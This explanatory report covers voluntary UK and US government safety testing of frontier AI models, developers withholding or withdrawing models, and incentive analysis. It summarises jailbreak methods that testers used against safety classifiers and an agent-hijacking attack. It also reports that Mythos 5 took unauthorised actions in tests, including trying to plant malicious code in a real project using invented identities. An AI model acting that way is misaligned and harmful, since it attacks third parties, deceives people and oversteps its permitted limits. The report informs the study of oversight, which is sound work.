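# Voluntary government safety testing of AI models: withdrawal, circumvention and unrepresentative test versions

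## Who tests AI models for governments, and on what terms

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Governments run these tests to learn whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and how much it can do without a person directing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, do this work. Both study models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

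Until a model is released, its developer controls every copy, so a government that wants to test it must ask for access or compel the developer to provide it. Britain and the United States have mostly asked. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, argues that the state should test models because companies do their own safety research to no common standard, and because some tests need national security knowledge that only governments hold.

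### The two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It used to belong to the science department, but its official page now lists it under the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its researchers study how far AI can assist cyberattacks, how well developers' protections work, whether models behave as intended, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

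The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, which NIST (2025) said would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

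The centre's safety mandate is narrower than AISI's, but it has a larger role in trade. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's staff make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." These examples don't include loss of human control over a model, which is a large part of AISI's programme. The staff also assess foreign models and represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that Washington considers burdensome.

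The administration hired and fired a director of the centre within days in April 2026, the Associated Press reported, and the replacement resigned a few months later, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

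### From checkpoint to release decision

An evaluation starts when the developer gives testers access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) at one point in training. The deployed system, which is the product people will use, adds instructions, tools, computing limits and safeguards to the weights. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls.

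Testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses their requests, so developers often supply versions with some safeguards reduced or removed. A helpful-only version goes furthest, because the developer trains it to comply with requests instead of refusing harmful ones. One evaluation can involve several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio examined a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

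The middle stages are easiest to follow in an older case, the joint test of OpenAI's o1 by AISI and its American counterpart in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the test step by step. OpenAI gave the testers access for a limited period. The version they received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so they first adjusted the prompts and added simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better tuned for tool use might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

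The institutes then used three kinds of test. In question answering, the model answered questions with known correct answers, and usually another model graded the answers before a human checked the grades. In agent tasks, the model used software tools in a virtual environment until it finished or reached a limit on steps. In the third kind, scientific experts watched the model work to understand strengths and failures that scores would not show. For comparison, the institutes also tested four earlier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

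The two institutes' tests of cyber capabilities ranked o1 differently. The US institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no other model completed, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the level it calls "cybersecurity apprentice," o1 solved 36% of tasks and the best comparison model solved 46%. The institutes cautioned that small differences may lie within the tests' margins of error. The choice of challenges clearly affects the results too.

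Such tests have had to get harder quickly. By 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had begun to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience, compared with less than a year for apprentice-level tasks.

The American testers gave o1 multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, and it did about as well as the best comparison models. It did better when they gave it bioinformatics software, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI ran its own biology tests but chose not to publish the findings.

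Tests of autonomous capabilities measure how much a model can do by itself. For o1, they covered software engineering and AI development. In one exercise, o1 had to improve the quality or speed of another machine-learning model. It averaged 48%, where 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved, and the best comparison model averaged 49%. The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts the institute's autonomy tasks into three groups: basic skills a model would need before it could do anything hazardous on its own, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers.

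Finally, the testers report their findings, which are advisory. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release on December 5, 2024, and published a summary on December 18. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The AI Security Institute has written that its evaluations are not "government safety certificates," and it never endorses a model as safe.

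The developer decides whether to release a model. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it now judged them good enough. Staff had written an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had made the final decision. The model came out two days after the announcement.

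### The agreements since 2023

The British arrangement grew out of the first major AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. AISI later agreed with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to Wikiwand's *AI Security Institute*. In April 2024 it also agreed to work with its American counterpart, which led to their joint testing of o1. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, according to the AI Safety Institute's review of its first year. That promise concerned the companies' own safety policies, and government testers' access still depended on separate agreements with each company.

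President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had meanwhile gone further than the voluntary agreements by imposing testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The voluntary agreements remained in place after the order was revoked. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source.

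On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST also said that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's priorities. The agreements allow testing before and after release, provide for work in classified settings, and let evaluators from other agencies take part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, unreleased models. NIST gave this total right after mentioning testing before and after release, and did not say how many models CAISI tested before release.

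### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was signing those agreements, the White House was preparing an executive order that went further. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release, according to press reports cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. The order he signed on June 2 was a scaled-back version, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

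Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers testing. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework. The text lists the Commerce Department only among those they must consult and does not name CAISI, although Reuters reported in October that the centre plays a role in the resulting system.

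Under section 3(a), officials develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials. On a plain reading, the definition would exclude a model with alarming biology capabilities but only modest hacking capabilities. Because the benchmark is classified, developers cannot reliably work out for themselves whether their models meet the threshold, though officials may share their assessments with them "as appropriate."

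Section 3(b) contains the voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It may help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only three and still be within the text. The period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come some time before public release. Press summaries tend to blur this distinction. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), for example, describes up to 30 days before companies release their models "more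 widely."

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. It does not rule out such requirements altogether, because section 5 preserves any authority departments already have under other laws, and Congress can still legislate. Section 5 also denies anyone an enforceable right under the order, so a developer unhappy with how the government handled its model could not sue under it.

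A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalised the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting the next day agreed to the framework, which the administration does not plan to publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed on the contents, who said that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and that officials from several agencies would conduct the reviews.

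### What "voluntary" means

Officials and companies describe all of these arrangements as voluntary, and the word covers three separate freedoms.

No British or American law obliges a company to make an agreement with AISI or CAISI, and section 3(b) of the order lists things that developers "would be able to" do. A company without an agreement can still have its models tested once they are public, but the government gets access no earlier than everyone else. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

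A developer that takes part also has no duty to submit any particular model. NIST says the CAISI agreements "enable" evaluation before release, which is weaker than requiring it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic let AISI test Claude Mythos 5 but kept the next version, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing.

A developer faces no legal penalty for withdrawing from testing. The order contains no fine or other sanction for a company that refuses or withdraws access, and AISI has no statutory power to demand a model.

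A company can have some of these freedoms without the others. A contract could bind it to submit every new model above some level of capability, while its competitors remained free never to sign. A statute could order all frontier developers to give access but set no fine for refusing, so a company could withdraw with few legal consequences. Mandatory access, a legal duty backed by a penalty, would remove all three freedoms for the models it covered. It would not by itself determine which checkpoint the developer hands over or how long the testers may keep it.

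Some observers doubt that the American framework is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a period of government review before release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, went further in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime." That overstates the text of the order, which lets a developer release a model without asking anyone. Whether the framework works like licensing in practice depends on how much a refusal would harm a company's other dealings with the government.

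## Why developers join, stay or leave

A developer free to refuse testing will take part only if it expects to benefit. Government testers have found serious flaws in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have praised the results. But testing also takes staff time and can uncover problems that delay a release, so the developers that expect the worst results have the strongest reason to avoid it.

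### What testing has delivered

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's security testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the product's release in July 2025. It found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

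At first the testers thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a technique for making an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

AISI spent longer on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave them helpful-only versions, prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and they attacked the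 safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI expected to catch anyone who tried.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges in a form that the filters missed, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The testers also split dangerous text into harmless-looking fragments and built software that improved their attacks automatically.

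These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include, and neither describes a finding that the company disputed or declined to act on. NIST (2025) did confirm that the security improvements resulted from CAISI's work. Flaws in safeguards also do a developer fairly little harm, because it can often repair them before anyone else finds out. A model that is itself dangerously good at hacking is much harder to fix, and such a finding can delay a release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

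### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. The net benefit of taking part in testing, compared with staying out, is

V + (1 − p)G − C − pL

V is the value of government goodwill and early information about flaws, which the developer gets whatever the result. G is the gain from a clean result, such as easier sales to cautious customers. C is the burden of providing access, including staff time and delay. L is the loss from a bad finding, and p is the developer's estimate of the probability of one.

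With the illustrative values V = 1, G = 4, C = 2 and L = 10, the net benefit is 1 + 4(1 − p) − 2 − 10p, or 3 − 14p. This is zero when p is 3/14, about 0.21, so a developer will stay out if it thinks a bad finding is more likely than that.

| Developer's estimate of a bad finding (p) | Net benefit of taking part | Net benefit if staying out costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
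| 0.3 | −1.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | −4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | −9.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose five developers each have a new model, and they estimate the probability of a bad finding at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Only the first three take part, so the two models that most need testing go untested. The average probability is about 0.12 for the tested models and 0.29 for all five. A government that judged the industry by its test results would think it much safer than it is.

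The cut-off depends on the terms of the test. If the testers agree to keep a bad finding private until the developer has dealt with it, L might fall to 5, and developers would take part as long as the probability of a bad finding was no more than one in three. If the testers ask for more access and C rises to 4, the cut-off drops to about 0.07. More thorough testing can therefore lead developers to withhold their riskier models.

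A large enough penalty for staying out removes the problem. A developer that submitted a model certain to fail would lose 11 (C + L − V). If the penalty is also 11, taking part is better than staying out by 14 − 14p, which is positive whenever p is below 1. This assumes the developer expects the penalty to be enforced. If it thinks the government would enforce it only half the time, the penalty has to be 22.

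### Whether silence gives a developer away

Economists have a well-known argument that no penalty for silence should be necessary, because people will take silence as a sign of bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a monopolist who sells apples by the box. Buyers know that a box may contain any number of apples up to 100 and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie about it.

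If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have made more money by promising "at least three." For the same reason, they should take a promise of "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best to tell them the true number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if the buyer will then think at least as well of the product as the full truth would justify. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. A buyer who understands how the salesman behaves also doesn't overrate products on average, so he must be right every time, and the salesman gains nothing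 by concealment.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that testing will spread by itself. If customers and governments treated every untested model as a failed one, the developer of the safest model would have it tested to escape suspicion. Suspicion would then fall more heavily on the remaining models, so the developer of the next safest would do the same, and so on. In the illustration, taking part is worthwhile for any p up to about 0.93 if silence harms a developer as much as a bad finding (10).

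Real markets don't usually work this well. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, examines why sellers often stay silent. The theory also depends on sellers telling the truth, which requires strong laws against fraud, according to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. Even if AI developers never lie about their tests, there are at least four reasons to doubt that silence will expose them.

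Testing is expensive. Grossman considers only disclosures that cost almost nothing to make or check, and he notes that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to ulcer research. AI testing is closer to the doctor's case than to the disclosures Grossman considers. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI, and Anthropic kept up daily contact with testers during critical periods. A smaller developer with a fairly safe model might decline because it can't spare the people. Once some safe developers stay out for that reason, outsiders can't assume that every absentee has something to hide.

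Outsiders also may not know whether a test took place. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders cannot check the equivalent claim about AI tests. NIST gave a total for CAISI's evaluations but no list of the models. A new model released without a government report might have gone untested or might have done badly in an unpublished test.

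Even when the public knows that a test took place, the results may stay secret. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recounts that the UK institute published early findings on four leading models without naming them. A developer whose model had done well therefore couldn't point to the result. Secrecy removes much of both the gain from a clean finding and the loss from a bad one. If G and L both fall to zero in the illustration, only V − C remains. Nobody takes part when goodwill is worth 1, and everybody does when it is worth 3, including developers whose models are certain to fail. Governments that keep results private give up the pressure of public suspicion, but they may see more of the worrying models.

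Readers who see only a short selection of test results can't easily tell how bad the rest are. Their position resembles that of the buyer in a variant of Milgrom's model, who can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the omitted data are no better than the weakest item reported, but can't tell how much worse they are.

A developer's silence can have an innocent explanation. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. An AI developer could plausibly say that its new model was only a minor update, or that it was worried about leaks. It may not even know whether a result would count as good news, since a high score on a hacking test would alarm a safety official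 but might well attract a military customer.

### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

American health insurance provides an unusually direct test of whether poor performers withhold their results. In the 1990s the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit body that accredits health plans, collected standard quality scores from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a type of managed health plan. The scores included how many children were fully vaccinated and how many women in a certain age group had recently had a mammogram. Reporting was voluntary for most plans. A plan could also submit its scores, forbid the NCQA to publish them, and remain eligible for accreditation.

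McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the plans from year to year. Of the 329 HMOs that published scores in 1997, 161 (49%) stopped publishing them the next year. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) stopped in 1999. The researchers ranked the plans on nine measures and adjusted for plan type and data collection method. The bottom third had 3.6 times the top third's odds of stopping in the first year and 5.7 times in the second.

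Quality differed widely between plans. For example, an average of 74.7% of 13-year-olds had complete immunisations in the top third of plans, compared with 32.4% in the bottom third. As McCormick and colleagues note, because weak plans left, the published average could rise while the care HMOs provided stayed the same or got worse. The same distortion appears in the example of the five AI models.

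It seems unlikely that most of the plans left because reporting was too expensive, since just over half of those that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to the NCQA, refusing only to have them published. The researchers had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking and had to rely on each plan's score from the year before it withdrew. They suspect that this made the link between low scores and withdrawal look weaker than it was, because a plan whose scores had since improved would probably have kept publishing.

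The NCQA's president, Margaret O'Kane, objected that the data were out of date. The NCQA had itself reported the pattern in 1998, and in 1999 it made public reporting a condition of accreditation. By 2002, O'Kane wrote, 85% of the HMOs in its database let it publish their scores, whereas 40% had withheld them in 1997. Excluding plans that had closed or merged, only five that had published scores in 2001 did not do so in 2002, and none of the five was accredited.

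No law required accreditation, but plans regarded it as "a marketing plus," according to HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws*. The drop in withdrawals was so steep that the new rule probably caused much of it, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. This suggests that an organisation without legal powers can keep companies in a programme if it controls something they want. Governments have similar leverage through their purchasing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments include independent audits of frontier developers in the requirements for public contracts.

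The comparison with AI is imperfect because the NCQA could compare hundreds of plans on the same measures, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and the tests change from one model to the next. Many of the HMOs that withdrew also kept giving the NCQA their data, but an AI developer that withholds a model before release leaves the government with no data of its own.

Voluntary programmes to reduce pollution have had mixed results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme encouraged firms to reduce their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals and let them choose how, as Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains. Studies that compared whole firms produced conflicting evidence on whether it worked, but *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, which compared individual facilities between 1988 and 1995, found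 that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

*Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues, 2010) used data on more than 100,000 facilities and found that plants were more likely to join Mexico's Clean Industry Program if regulators had recently fined them. This is the reverse of what happened with the HMOs, probably because regulators were already scrutinising these plants, so staying out was no longer comfortable. After the plants completed the programme, however, regulators fined them almost as often as they fined plants that had never joined. Pressure can bring the worst performers into a voluntary programme without improving them much.

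### How the option of leaving affects testers

A developer's freedom to leave may also influence how testers behave. In the illustration, taking part is worth 0.9 to a developer that puts the probability of a bad finding at 0.15. If the testers ask for three more weeks of access, and granting it would lower the developer's payoff by 1, the developer is better off leaving. Testers who want to see its next model will keep the burden of their requests below 0.9, and they may do so even if the developer never threatens to leave. The same reasoning applies to a harshly worded report, which raises L.

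The testers have some bargaining power, because a developer that leaves gives up goodwill and free expert help. Losing these probably matters most to companies that value the government's knowledge of national security, which both OpenAI and Anthropic mention as a reason for taking part.

No direct public evidence so far shows that AISI or CAISI has softened a demand or a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, but such evidence would be hard to obtain. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Published results seldom give readers enough detail to tell whether someone toned down or withheld a negative finding.

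The nearest evidence concerns researchers outside government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes earlier research which found that companies discourage safety work by "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who reveal flaws in their systems. The threat comes from terms of service that often prohibit such research, and researchers who break them risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. A government institute with a signed agreement is in a stronger position, but it still needs the company's permission.

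Private evaluators, who work for developers by invitation or for a fee, are evidently worried that developers could influence their reports. In September 2026, after several companies had promised to place independent evaluators inside their organisations, more than 100 researchers and others in the field signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and for a ban on any payment that depends on the findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation still "relies on the goodwill" of a few companies and reports that disputes over publication have already begun.

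Some developers have accepted limits on their influence over outside evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. A right to publish, agreed in advance, makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, although the company can still choose not to invite the evaluator back.

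OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September 2026, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily, but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

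## Models withheld from government testers

AISI has missed early access to important models in two periods. In early 2024, developers were slow to hand over models they had offered to share. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked developers to hold models back.

### Early access in 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley summit that November, these companies and several others agreed to work with governments on testing new models. The promises were not binding and did not specify which models the companies would provide, how long before release, or with how many safeguards removed.

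Disagreements followed within months. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted the institute to explain what tests it was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having given the institute early access. Anthropic had launched its Claude 3 models in March and had not yet allowed pre-release testing either. Google DeepMind had given the most access, letting the institute test its most capable Gemini models before their full release. Politico relied largely on unnamed people close to the matter.

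Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Anthropic's difficulty proved solvable, and the company gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. OpenAI provided o1 later that year. Better procedures would not have resolved Clegg's objection, though. He questioned why an American company should answer to a British tester when an American one existed, and the White House took a similar view two years later.

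### The US export restriction of June 2026

By 2026 AISI was testing Anthropic's most capable models. In April it published an evaluation of an early version of Claude Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's next generation consisted of Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards and was meant for everyone. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before launch, alongside the US government, private testers and Anthropic's staff.

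On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that stopped foreign access to both models. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, but its existence and main terms are well established. Anthropic announced the order the same day. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Reuters obtained a copy, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

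According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department also treated remote access as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let a foreign person send questions to a model whose weights stayed on its servers.

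These terms also applied to AISI. Axios reported that the order blocked foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. An AISI researcher in London who sent Mythos 5 even one test question would have been a foreign person receiving an export. American evaluators had the same problem with their foreign staff. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

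Downing Street spent the following weekend asking for a British exemption, and Washington replied that there was "zero chance," according to an unnamed source cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that the company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It also wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

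Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so an independent tester could have helped settle the disagreement. AISI was one of the few bodies outside the United States that already knew these safeguards well, but the order denied it access during the dispute.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Fable 5 was back on public sale by July 1. Anthropic said it was working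 with the government to offer Mythos 5 to international partners too.

AISI quickly regained access to Mythos 5. In July, while AISI was testing the model's hacking abilities, the model attacked real people unconnected to the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident. According to eWeek, AISI had this access while Anthropic was still limiting the model to selected US organisations. So a rule that only Americans could use a model did not always prevent British testers from using it.

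The end of the directive left it unclear whether the Commerce Department could lawfully issue another. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

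### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. They are the same model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable US organisations had received access.

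Because Fable 5.1 was on general sale, the institute could study the underlying model from the first day. But it could not report problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch. It also lacked the version best suited to measuring dangerous capabilities, since Fable 5.1 blocks some hacking and biology requests.

These losses were important for this model. Anthropic says in its system card that the pair has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80%. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. AISI, which had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving, was well placed to check the claimed improvement but couldn't do so before release.

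At least one American evaluator, METR, did get early access to Mythos 5.1. It had ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning, and also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an Anthropic staff member (METR, 2026). But METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, and it called its assessment preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Its work was therefore no substitute for the cyber testing that AISI would probably have done.

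News reports differ on how unusual the episode was. The Financial Times, as relayed by The Next Web, described it as the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls it the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Both descriptions conflict with Politico's report that Anthropic launched Claude 3 in early 2024 without British testing. A safer description is the first known case since Anthropic and AISI began working together on pre-release tests.

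Anthropic gave no reason. It wrote in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The limit on access can't be the full explanation, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one. The June export order doesn't explain it either, since the Commerce Department had ended that order two months earlier. An unpublished successor order is conceivable, but no report has described one.

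Another possibility is the July incident. According to eWeek, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over the project's maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring.

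IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not link its decision to AISI's findings. The findings might have made the company want better containment before it gave outsiders a stronger hacking model, or it might have resented the publicity, but no public evidence supports either explanation. OpenAI still let the institute examine GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, although OpenAI's agents had also taken unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

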